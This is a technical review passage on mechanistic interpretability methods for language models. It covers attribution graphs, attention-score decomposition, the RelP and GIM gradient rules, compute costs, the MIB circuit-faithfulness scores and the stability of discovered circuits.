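Each target needs its own backward pass. With about a hundred active features per token, a full graph for a 20-token prompt takes about 2,000 passes. Training the dictionary takes far more compute. Ameisen and colleagues estimate 210 hours on an H100, a data-centre chip, for two million features on Gemma-2-2B, and 3,844 hours for five million on Gemma-2-9B. Researchers can skip this training where trained transcoders already exist. Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025) announced a public library for open models, and the package *circuit-tracer* computes the direct effects among transcoder features and lets users test them by setting features to chosen values.

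### Testing the graphs in the real model

To test a graph, Ameisen and colleagues change the value of a group of features, insert the changed contributions over a range of layers, and run the original model from the end of that range. When Haiku was completing the sum 36 + 59, they reversed the sign of the features for the final digit 6, and the model answered 98 instead of 95. The features for the rough size of the sum hardly changed, as expected from the graph.

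A test of this kind provides little evidence about a single edge. During the intervention, Ameisen and colleagues hold the attention weights at their original values and fix the MLP outputs within the intervention's range of layers, which makes the real model linear along the same paths as the graph. They concede that direct edges are "nearly forced to be confirmed", and that the result is guaranteed if the range ends at the target's layer. The test is informative about the later effects, when the target changes other features.

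They measured this on 20 prompts by removing each feature in the graph in turn and recording the changes in later features. The relative size of each change had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the graph's influence score for the pair, which adds up all paths between the two features. This is good evidence that the graphs identify the features that matter most to a later feature, but not that they predict the size or direction of an effect. The influence score divides the absolute value of each edge by the total going into its target, so two paths that cancel each other both add to the score.

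A stricter test compares the modified model with the original after the same change. One layer after the change, the shifts in the two models' activations had a cosine similarity of about 0.8 and a normalized squared error of about 0.4. If the error is relative to the true shift, most of it comes from the difference in direction, since a vector at that angle has an error of at least $1 - 0.8^2 = 0.36$ at any scale. The predicted shift was therefore about the right size and in roughly the right direction. The errors grew over the following layers, and the predicted sizes became badly wrong. Ameisen and colleagues suspect the cause is the frozen normalization, because normalization in the original model would rescale the residual stream as the change grew. Larger dictionaries did slightly worse on direction and clearly worse on size, even though they reproduced the MLP outputs better.

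The test held the attention weights fixed in the original model too, so these numbers don't measure what happens when a feature changes those weights.

### What an edge leaves out

Suppose an attention head puts a weight of 0.4 on an earlier token, and the token adds 4 to a later feature's score per unit of attention, so it contributes 1.6. Suppose too that one feature at that token makes the head attend there but adds nothing to what the head copies. If we remove this feature, the weight falls to 0.1, the rest of the attention goes to tokens that contribute nothing, and the score falls by 1.2. The edge from this feature to the later one is still zero, because the graph holds the attention weights fixed.

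Ameisen and colleagues describe prompts where holding attention patterns fixed makes a graph useless. One starts with a sentence about visiting "Aunt Sally" and later stops after the word "Aunt". Haiku predicts "Sally", and the graph has a strong edge from features on the earlier "Sally" to the output. It doesn't show that the heads attend to that token because "Aunt" came before it. In a multiple-choice question about the end of the Second World War, the graph similarly traces the answer "B" to the letter B in the list of options.

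### Attributing an attention score to pairs of features

Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, filled part of this gap. A head's score for a pair of tokens, before the softmax, is the product of a query and a key, and each of these is a linear function of the residual stream at its own token. If both streams are sums of features, the score is a sum over pairs of features. Ge and colleagues had given the same decomposition in 2024. With the normalization scales $\rho_t$ and $\rho_p$ held fixed, it is

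$$s_{tp} = \frac{1}{\rho_t\,\rho_p\sqrt{d_k}} \sum_{i,j} f_i(t)\, f_j(p)\; (W_Q v_i)\cdot(W_K v_j) \;+\; \text{terms with biases and errors}.$$

Each term measures how much feature $i$ at the attending token and feature $j$ at the attended token jointly raise the score. With 100 active features at each token, each head has 10,000 terms per pair of tokens, so researchers list only the largest.

To know which heads to examine, one needs each head's share of an edge between two features. When the features are several layers apart, the number of routes through successive heads grows exponentially with the distance. Kamath and colleagues therefore train a sparse autoencoder on the residual stream at every layer and draw edges only between neighbouring layers, where each route passes through at most one head. They give the part that head $h$ carries as

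$$a_s\, a_t\, \big(v_t \cdot O_h V_h v_s\big)\, A^h_{tp},$$

where $a_s$ and $a_t$ are the values of the two features, $O_h$ and $V_h$ are the head's output and value matrices, and $A^h_{tp}$ is its attention weight. The formula uses the target's direction $v_t$, not its encoder row, and multiplies by the target's value. It ranks heads by their part in an edge but does not give the change in the target's score.

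Without transcoders, edges through an MLP are ordinary gradients again, and their accuracy depends on the linearization point. Kamath and colleagues accepted this limitation because the alternatives they tried, including transcoders for attention layers, left larger errors.

On the "Aunt Sally" prompt, the terms showed heads that tend to attend to names in general and, more specifically, to the names of aunts and uncles. To check this, Kamath and colleagues reduced the feature for aunts' and uncles' names on the "Sally" token, but only where it entered the keys of 3 to 10% of the model's heads. Haiku stopped predicting "Sally" and named generic aunts instead. In another case, the model had to say whether a banana is yellow. Some heads attended to "banana" when the stated colour fitted, and others when it did not. Swapping one "yellow" feature for one "red" feature on the query side of these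 heads changed the answer from yes to no. These are case studies with hand-picked features and heads, and Kamath and colleagues report no overall error for the predicted scores.

Attributions to a head's attention scores also don't measure changes in its attention weights. A feature that adds 2 to the head's score for every token gets a large attribution at each token, but the weights stay the same because the softmax is unaffected by equal increases. Kamath and colleagues acknowledge that their method does not explain how tokens compete in the softmax. The new weights after a change in one feature are easy to compute. The feature's terms at each token sum to the change in that token's score, and recomputing the softmax from the new scores gives the new weights, as in the repair by Kramár and colleagues.

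Other researchers decompose attention scores without a large dictionary. Franco and Crovella (2025), in *Pinpointing Attention-Causal Communication in Language Models*, look for low-dimensional signals in a token's state that a head uses when it attends. *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances* (2026) splits a head's query and key spaces into subspaces for particular features, then measures how much each subspace adds to the attention scores and how much remains unexplained.

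### Relevance patching

Training transcoders for a large model takes a lot of compute. Keeping the model and changing its gradients takes less. *RelP* (Rezaei Jafari, Eberle and colleagues, 2025) replaces the gradient in the attribution patching formula with a coefficient $\rho$ from layer-wise relevance propagation, an older method that divides a network's output among its inputs, layer by layer, so that the total stays the same. For a component with original value $a_0$ and replacement value $a_1$, the estimate is $(a_1 - a_0)\cdot\rho$. This takes the same compute as attribution patching.

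The table compares the rules with those of the linear graphs and of GIM, the method of Edin and colleagues.

| Step | Linear feature graph | RelP | GIM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normalization scale | constant | constant | constant |
| Attention softmax | constant weights | constant weights | gradient of a flatter softmax |
| Query times key | no gradient | no gradient | half the gradient |
| Attention weight times value | gradient to the value only | gradient to the value only | half the gradient |
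| Activation function | transcoder replaces it | ratio of output to input | ordinary gradient |
| Multiplicative gate in the MLP | transcoder replaces it | half the gradient | half the gradient |

GELU multiplies its input $z$ by $\Phi(z)$, the probability that a standard normal variable is below $z$. RelP's rule for activation functions holds $\Phi(z)$ constant, so the slope becomes the output divided by the input. This is the slope of the line from the origin to the point on the GELU curve at the original input, and it gives the exact change in the neuron's output if the replacement input is zero. For other replacements, it can be more or less accurate than the gradient.

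| Neuron's input goes from | Exact change in output | Gradient at the original value | RelP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 to 0 | −1.95 | −2.17 | −1.95 |
| 2 to 1 | −1.11 | −1.09 | −0.98 |
| −2 to 2 | 2.00 | −0.34 | 0.09 |

In the last row, where the patch switches the neuron on, both estimates miss the effect. For a ReLU neuron, the ratio equals the gradient, so the rule doesn't change the estimate.

Rezaei Jafari and colleagues tested RelP on 100 name-completion prompt pairs in eight models with up to seven billion parameters. They patched the residual stream, attention outputs and MLP outputs, and measured the effect on the difference between the two names' logits. RelP agreed with activation patching better than attribution patching did, most clearly for the residual stream and MLP outputs. For the MLP outputs of GPT-2 Large, the correlation with activation patching was 0.956 for RelP and 0.006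 for attribution patching.

A few extreme errors can bring a correlation close to zero, so most of the estimates may still have been good. Nanda had already found that attribution patching fails badly on the first MLP layer of GPT-2 Small. Baroni and colleagues removed normalization from GPT-2 Small altogether and the estimates did not get better, so the improvement probably came from the rules for attention and activation functions rather than from frozen normalization.

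RelP holds the attention weights constant, so it misses every effect through queries and keys, yet its estimates still came close to the exact effects. One reason may be that the components were whole activation vectors, which may affect the output mostly through what later heads copy and less through where they attend. RelP's estimate would be close to zero for a feature that acts mainly by redirecting attention, however large the true effect. Rezaei Jafari and colleagues also used RelP to find circuits of dictionary features in Pythia-70M, but they compared the circuits' faithfulness, not the estimated effect of each feature.

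### Softmax redistribution and GIM

GIM keeps the gradient through the attention weights but modifies it to account for attention self-repair. When one token's attention score is lowered, the softmax shifts weight from that token to another with the same value vector. The output then changes only if both scores are lowered, and Edin and colleagues designed GIM to estimate this joint effect.

During the backward pass, GIM takes the gradient through a softmax recomputed with all scores divided by a temperature of 2. This flattens the weights, so tokens whose values differ from those of the top-scoring tokens get enough weight to affect the gradient. For example, suppose the scores are 6, 6 and 0, and the metric rises by 1 per unit of weight on either of the first two tokens. The gradient with respect to the first two scores is normally close to zero because the third token has only about 0.1%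 of the weight. A temperature of 2 raises that weight to about 2.4%, which makes the gradient larger.

| Change in the scores | Exact effect | Ordinary gradient | Gradient at temperature 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One score from 6 to 0 | −0.001 | −0.004 | −0.036 |
| Both scores from 6 to 0 | −0.332 | −0.007 | −0.071 |

The flatter softmax raises the estimate for the joint change from 2% to 21% of the true effect, but it makes the estimate for the single change about 29 times too large. In the earlier saturation example, moving a head's attention raised the metric by 1.99. Attribution patching predicted an increase of 0.044, and the flatter softmax predicts 0.39. Recomputing the softmax exactly gives 1.99, but only for a specific change in the query or key.

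The other two rules cover normalization and products. Edin and colleagues hold the normalization scale constant because removing one component shrinks the stream, and the division then enlarges what remains, which hides part of the removal's effect. They also halve the gradient wherever the model multiplies two quantities that depend on the same input. In their example, an attention score is the product of a query $4x$ and a key $5x$, with $x = 3$. Setting $x$ to zero lowers the score by 180, but the gradient estimate is 360, so halving it gives the right answer.

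Halving works there because, for a product of this kind, half the gradient at 3 is the gradient at 1.5, the midpoint between the original value and zero. If the replacement value is 2 instead, the true change is −100, but the gradient predicts −120 and half the gradient predicts −60. Edin and colleagues also concede that dividing by two is too coarse when a component feeds the query much more than the key.

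They tested the temperature rule by removing the two largest attention scores separately and together. In Llama-3.2-1B, on a fact-checking dataset, the joint effect on the output was consistently larger than the sum of the separate effects, and the rule's flatter softmax matched the joint effect better than the ordinary gradient did. They tested only cases they had selected because redistribution was present, and reported the results as scatter plots without an overall error.

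Edin and colleagues also tested how much each rule in GIM contributes. They used GIM to find the input tokens that matter most for an answer, and scored it by how much the model's prediction worsens without those tokens. On yes-or-no questions with Gemma-2-2B, the full method scored 0.59. The score fell to 0.37 without the frozen normalization, 0.09 without the halving, and 0.53 without the temperature rule, which is aimed at redistribution. The temperature rule contributed the least on this dataset. Across the five models compared, dropping it never changed the score by more than 0.06, and for two of them the score went up.

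GIM takes the same number of passes as attribution patching, plus one extra softmax per head in the backward pass. Zhang and Wang found that it did poorly on the most important single heads, as one would expect from a method that targets joint effects. Edin and colleagues say that the choice between single and joint effects depends on the causal question. GIM assumes that a change always reaches all the interacting scores, which they acknowledge can be false for a particular input or component.

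### Exact answers about a modified model

Each of these methods computes definite effects, but in a system other than the original model. A transcoder can reproduce an MLP's output and still compute it differently, so it may respond differently to a change absent from its training data. Ameisen and colleagues raise this objection themselves and say that even zero reconstruction error would not rule it out. On the Copenhagen prompt, ordinary transcoders showed Copenhagen and Denmark features reinforcing each other over several layers. If the real model does this, the cross-layer graph has the wrong causal structure, even though its output on the prompt is exactly right.

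They reply partly that they train on varied text and make the transcoder match the MLP output at every layer, which leaves less room for a different mechanism. But they mainly treat a graph as a source of hypotheses, which they test by intervening in the real model. The case studies support this, but the tests were lenient. Ameisen and colleagues usually changed several features at once and chose the layer range with the largest effect. They often had to push features to negative multiples of their values, because setting them to zero did not change the output enough. Passing such a test shows that an influence in the graph is real, but not necessarily that its size is correct.

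A more direct defence of freezing attention is that the direct effect given this prompt's attention pattern is a real quantity, and often the one a researcher wants. It would be a mistake to read it as the total effect, since the two can differ substantially. In the "Aunt Sally" experiment, Kamath and colleagues had to alter more than twice as many heads to get the same result when they let the other heads respond normally as when they froze them. They suspect that later heads started attending to "Sally" once the altered ones had stopped.

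The objection matters less for RelP and GIM, since both leave the forward pass unchanged and one can compare their scores with patches in the real model. One can measure the part missing from a frozen graph by patching the feature twice, once with the later attention weights free to change and once with them held at their original values. Tanyel and Ayvaz define the effect through attention weights as the difference between these two results.

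## What each method costs and whether it finds better circuits

Estimating effects with gradients is only worthwhile if it takes less compute than measuring them exactly. The saving depends on the method and on how many effects a researcher wants. The table counts passes for one prompt pair and one output metric. It leaves out the unaltered run on each prompt, which every method needs. $N$ is the number of components to score, $L$ the number of model layers, $K$ the number of steps, and $G$ the number of successive groups of nodes in the model, such as its dictionaries.

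| Method | Forward passes | Backward passes |
|---|---|---|
| Exact patching | $N$ | 0 |
| One gradient (attribution patching, RelP, GIM) | 0 | 1 |
| One gradient, with the softmax recomputed for queries and keys | compute of less than 2 | 1 |
| One gradient with GradDrop | 0 | $1 + (L+1)/2$ |
| Path average, one component at a time | $KN$ | $KN$ |
| Path average, one group at a time | $KG$ | $KG$ |
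| Path average over the inputs (EAP-IG) | $K$ | $K$ |
| Curvature correction, all components together | $K-1$ | $2K$ |
| Curvature correction, one component at a time | $(K-1)N$ | $2KN$ |
| Frozen graph of transcoder features | 0 | 1 per target |

The row for frozen graphs leaves out the training of the transcoders, which takes far more compute than any of the passes.

Path averages vary most in how much compute they need, because that depends on what the researcher moves along the path. Gemma-2-2B has 26 layers, so three dictionaries per layer give 78 successive groups of features. Each group depends on the groups before it, so a researcher who wants separate node scores has to move the groups one at a time. With ten steps per group, this takes 780 forward and 780 backward passes, while attribution patching takes one backward pass.

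If a backward pass takes as much compute as two forward passes, as Nanda assumed, the path average takes the compute of 2,340 forward passes. With about 100 active features per dictionary, exact patching takes 7,800 forward passes for a single token and 156,000 for a 20-token prompt. The path average takes about 67 times less compute than exact patching on the whole prompt, but only about 3 times less on one token.

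Exact patching takes even longer for edges. Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, count two forward passes per edge on each prompt. GPT-2 Small has 32,491 edges between its heads and MLPs, so 100 prompts would take about 6.5 million passes. Zhang and Wang scored all these edges on 100 prompts with a single gradient in 1.6 seconds.

Scoring the edges took 4.9 seconds with EAP-IG, 5.8 seconds with one curvature correction and 4.5 seconds with five corrected steps. Five steps can't involve less work than one, so these times probably depend more on the software than on the number of passes. Testing the circuits afterwards took another 12 to 24 minutes whichever method scored the edges, so for a model this small the choice of method hardly changes the total time.

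### When there are many targets

The saving can disappear when the targets are many later features instead of one output metric. The count below is derived from how the passes work and is not a published result.

Suppose we want the effect of each of $S$ earlier features on each of $T$ later ones. A backward pass starts from one target and gives its gradient with respect to every source, so gradients take $T$ backward passes. A patched run changes one source and shows the change in every target, so exact patching takes $S$ forward passes. If a backward pass takes $r$ times as much compute as a forward pass, gradients take less compute only when

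$$rT < S .$$

With $r = 2$, gradients take less compute than exact patching only when there are more than twice as many sources as targets. For 7,800 sources and one target, gradients take as much compute as 2 forward passes, while exact patching takes 7,800. For 100 sources and 100 targets, gradients take as much as 200 forward passes and exact patching takes 100. In that case exact patching is faster, and it has no approximation error.

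This comparison assumes one prompt pair, a separate effect for each source, and passes that cover the same layers. $S$ includes only features whose values change, and counts a feature once for each token position. One backward pass is enough to find the effect on a weighted sum of the targets, because the sum is a single number. Averaging the gradient along a path that moves all the sources together multiplies the number of gradient passes by the number of steps.

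Exact patching also shows the changes in later features that were off, for which the gradient is zero.

In a frozen graph of transcoder features, nearly every active feature is both a source and a target, so $S$ and $T$ are about equal. The 2,000 or so backward passes for a 20-token prompt are therefore no more efficient than the same number of forward passes through the frozen model.

### Ranking with gradients and checking exactly

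Kramár and colleagues rank all components by the absolute value of their gradient estimates, then patch them in that order, a step they call verification. Usually only a few components matter, so patching can stop early, which takes far less compute than patching everything. Checking the top 1,024 of the 2.7 billion neuron nodes in the Chinchilla example takes 1,024 forward passes.

False negatives matter much more than false positives when researchers check the ranked components by patching them exactly. If a component with no effect ranks 10th, one forward pass is enough to catch the mistake. But if the fifth most important component ranks 50,000th, the researcher has to patch 50,000 components to find it and will probably stop long before that.

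Kramár and colleagues rely on this checking when they combine prompts. They want the absolute value of a component's average effect, but they rank components by the average of the absolute estimates. This prevents errors of opposite sign on different prompts from canceling and pushing an important component down the ranking. It also gives a high rank to a component that raises the metric on half the prompts and lowers it equally on the other half, even though its average effect is zero. Checking then removes that component.

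The AtP\* paper compared methods by the total compute needed to find and verify the $K$ components with the largest true effects, including the compute for the estimates. A perfect ranking would take $K$ forward passes. Attribution patching took less compute than every alternative without gradients, including patching components in random order, patching random subsets, and patching fixed blocks and then searching the blocks with the largest effects. AtP\* improved on attribution patching, but GradDrop's extra backward passes made it look worse on a summary over many values of $K$, because GradDrop runs them even when there is no false negative to fix.

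When the target is a later feature that is off in the original run, every estimate is zero, so the researcher has to rank the sources by their estimated effect on the target's score before the threshold is applied.

### Two scores for a circuit

Checking components one at a time doesn't show whether they make a good circuit together. *MIB*, the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025), compares methods on that question. Its four tasks are completing a name, adding and subtracting small numbers, answering multiple-choice questions about the colours of objects, and answering school science questions. The language models range from GPT-2 Small to Llama 3.1 8B. All the scores concern the model's output.

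Each prompt comes with a fixed second prompt. To test a circuit, one replaces the values on all edges outside it with values from the second prompt. The metric $m$ is the logit of the original prompt's correct answer minus the logit of the second prompt's correct answer. The faithfulness of circuit $C$ is

$$f(C) = \frac{m(C) - m(\varnothing)}{m(\text{full model}) - m(\varnothing)},$$

where $\varnothing$ is the empty circuit, with every component replaced. A faithfulness of 1 means that the circuit gives the same logit difference as the full model.

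To avoid depending on one circuit size, Mueller and colleagues build a circuit $C_k$ for each of ten proportions $k$ of the edges, from 0.1% to 100%. They then compute two scores:

$$\mathrm{CPR} = \int_0^1 f(C_k)\,dk, \qquad \mathrm{CMD} = \int_0^1 \lvert 1 - f(C_k)\rvert\,dk .$$

The circuit performance ratio (CPR) is the average faithfulness over all sizes, and higher is better. The circuit-model distance (CMD) is the average distance from the full model's behaviour, and 0 is best. According to *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025), CPR may be more useful for finding components that help the model do the task, and CMD for explaining everything the model does, including the parts that make its answers worse.

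CPR can exceed 1 because a circuit that leaves out harmful components can outperform the full model. A CPR of 3 means that the circuits' average logit difference, measured relative to the empty circuit, is three times the full model's. A high CPR is therefore not evidence that a circuit behaves like the model.

Both integrals give equal weight to equal ranges of $k$, so circuits with more than 10% of the edges account for 90% of the score. A method that is much better at finding circuits with under 1% of the edges scores only slightly higher, even though researchers can interpret only small circuits.

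Edin and colleagues object that CMD penalizes methods for correctly finding harmful components. Suppose four components have effects of −0.8, 0.6, 0.6 and 0.6, the effects are additive, and the full model scores 1. Adding components in order of absolute size gives faithfulness values of −0.8, −0.2, 0.4 and 1, which are on average 0.9 away from 1. A method that wrongly ranks the harmful component last gets a better CMD score, because its values of 0.6, 1.2, 1.8 and 1 are on average only 0.35 away.

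### How the methods rank

In the original benchmark, gradient attribution and methods that train a mask to choose the edges did best at finding circuits. In June 2026, Zhang and Wang published scores for four gradient methods on six combinations of model and task. Each cell gives CPR, then CMD.

| Model and task | Single gradient | EAP-IG | One curvature correction | Five corrected steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
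| GPT-2 Small, names | 1.19, 0.0352 | 1.83, 0.0321 | 2.11, 0.0245 | 2.24, 0.0253 |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B, names | 0.27, 0.0407 | 1.64, 0.0192 | 1.57, 0.0181 | 1.76, 0.0176 |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B, colours | 0.86, 0.0857 | 1.15, 0.0703 | 0.95, 0.0597 | 1.33, 0.0270 |
| Gemma-2-2B, names | 1.28, 0.0445 | 3.29, 0.0541 | 1.35, 0.0509 | 2.15, 0.0544 |
| Gemma-2-2B, colours | 1.47, 0.0705 | 1.58, 0.0779 | 1.80, 0.0924 | 1.97, 0.0509 |
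| Gemma-2-2B, easy science | 1.43, 0.0368 | 1.60, 0.0433 | 1.76, 0.0238 | 1.94, 0.0168 |

Five corrected steps scored better than the single gradient and EAP-IG on both CPR and CMD in five of the six rows. The exception is name completion in Gemma-2-2B, where EAP-IG had by far the highest CPR and the single gradient had the lowest CMD. EAP-IG had a higher CPR than the single gradient in every row, but a worse CMD on all three Gemma tasks.

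The curvature methods may have used much more compute than EAP-IG. Zhang and Wang describe their curvature scores as exact scores for isolated edges, and computing those takes at least one Hessian-vector product per edge on each prompt. For GPT-2 Small and 100 prompts, that is more than 3 million products. That many can't run in the 5.8 seconds they report for one correction, so they must have timed a version that corrects all edges together.

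They also give a single score per method, with no uncertainty range, and include no Llama results. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) applies RelP's gradient rules to the benchmark's path-average methods on Llama 3.1. Averaged over three random seeds, RelP had the lowest CMD on three of five tasks and the second lowest on the other two. The paper took the competing methods' scores from the original benchmark paper instead of rerunning them.

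### Why better estimates may not give better circuits

An estimate of a component's effect describes what happens when only that component changes. A circuit test replaces everything outside the circuit at once, so its result also depends on interactions between components.

Suppose either of two heads can supply the right answer, and the metric is $a + b - ab$, where $a$ and $b$ are the heads' contributions, each equal to 1 in the original run and 0 after replacement. Patching either head alone leaves the metric at 1, so the exact effect of each is 0. A researcher who selected heads by their exact individual effects would leave out both, and the circuit would fail. Averaging the gradient along a path that moves both contributions together gives ½ for each head, so this method keeps both.

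This may help explain EAP-IG's high CPR on name completion in Gemma-2-2B, since GPT-2 Small has backup heads for the same task. Zhang and Wang don't test this explanation.

A circuit depends only on which components score above the cutoff, so reducing errors in the scores helps only if it moves a component across the cutoff. In Zhang and Wang's tests, one curvature correction made the estimates for typical attention heads much more accurate. But Kendall's τ, which measures how well the estimated ranking agrees with the ranking from exact patching (1 means identical), rose by at most 0.015. On name completion in GPT-2 Small, the single gradient had already found 19 of the 20 most important heads, and the correction added the last one.

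The gain is larger when the cutoff falls among components that the single gradient ranks badly. On the later-year task in GPT-2 Small, five corrected steps raised the share of the top five heads found from 70% to 83%.

EAP-GP, which averages gradients along a path that the gradients themselves determine, often gave more faithful circuits than EAP-IG, even though its scores do not approximate the effect of patching. A circuit's faithfulness is therefore a poor test of the accuracy of the estimates used to find it.

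### How much circuits change with the prompts

Even exact effects vary from prompt to prompt. If a component's effect has mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$ across prompts, its average over $n$ prompts has a typical error of $\sigma/\sqrt{n}$. When $\sigma$ is three times $\mu$, the typical error over 100 prompts is still 30% of the mean. Two components whose means differ by less than this can swap places in the ranking when the researcher draws new prompts, even with a more accurate gradient method.

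Méloux and colleagues computed the exact effect of every edge on each prompt for name completion in GPT-2 Small and found that the effects varied widely. Gradient approximations added more variation, and selecting a circuit from the averaged scores amplified it.

They then repeated the search for circuits, changing one part of the procedure at a time. They resampled the prompts to make 100 new datasets, paraphrased the prompts, varied the strength of the noise that produced the replacement values, and switched between mean and median scores. They estimated effects with a single gradient, with two forms of EAP-IG, and with an average of the gradients on the two prompts. The models were GPT-2 Small and two versions of Llama-3.2-1B, and the tasks were name completion, subject-verb agreement, and naming a later year.

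Méloux and colleagues compared two circuits by dividing the number of edges they share by the number that appear in at least one of them. Two circuits of 100 edges that share 50 score 50/150, or 0.33. The circuits differed greatly in nearly every test. When they varied several choices at once on the later-year task in GPT-2 Small, no method consistently gave more stable circuits than the others. They recommend that researchers routinely resample their data and report how much the circuit changes.

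Variation between prompts can be real rather than a fault of the method. Kramár and colleagues saw a few components that mattered only for one particular name. Such a component has a small average effect, so whether it enters the circuit depends on how often that name occurs. Two circuits with little overlap can also both reproduce the model's behaviour if some components are interchangeable.

The variation makes small differences between benchmark scores hard to interpret. In Zhang and Wang's table, the CMD scores for one and five corrected steps on GPT-2 Small differ by 0.0008, and without repeated runs this difference could easily be due to chance.

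Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (*Beyond Patching*, November 2026) try to make circuits more stable by finding them without replacement values. They take 100 examples of a task, write five paraphrases of each, and compute the gradient of the task loss with respect to the model's weights, not its activations. Averaging the gradients over paraphrases weakens whatever depends on the wording. They group each layer's attention heads together and treat its MLP as a separate group. For each group, they use singular value decomposition to find a few directions that account for 95% of the squared size of the gradients. A head or MLP matrix scores highly if it makes up a large part of those directions and its group's gradients agree across examples.

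They tested the rankings by patching the top-ranked attention heads and measuring how quickly the task metric changed. On six tasks in GPT-2 Small, the method did about as well as or better than the single gradient and EAP-IG. On four of them, it was ahead of both among the top ten heads. Ranking the heads by the size of the same gradients did little better than ranking them at random.

These tests show that a researcher can rank heads well without designing a second prompt, although evaluating the ranking still required one. They don't show that the circuits are more stable, because two different sets of heads can change the metric equally quickly. The scores also don't estimate the effect of any particular change in an activation. Zhang and colleagues scored whole heads and MLP matrices, not dictionary features.
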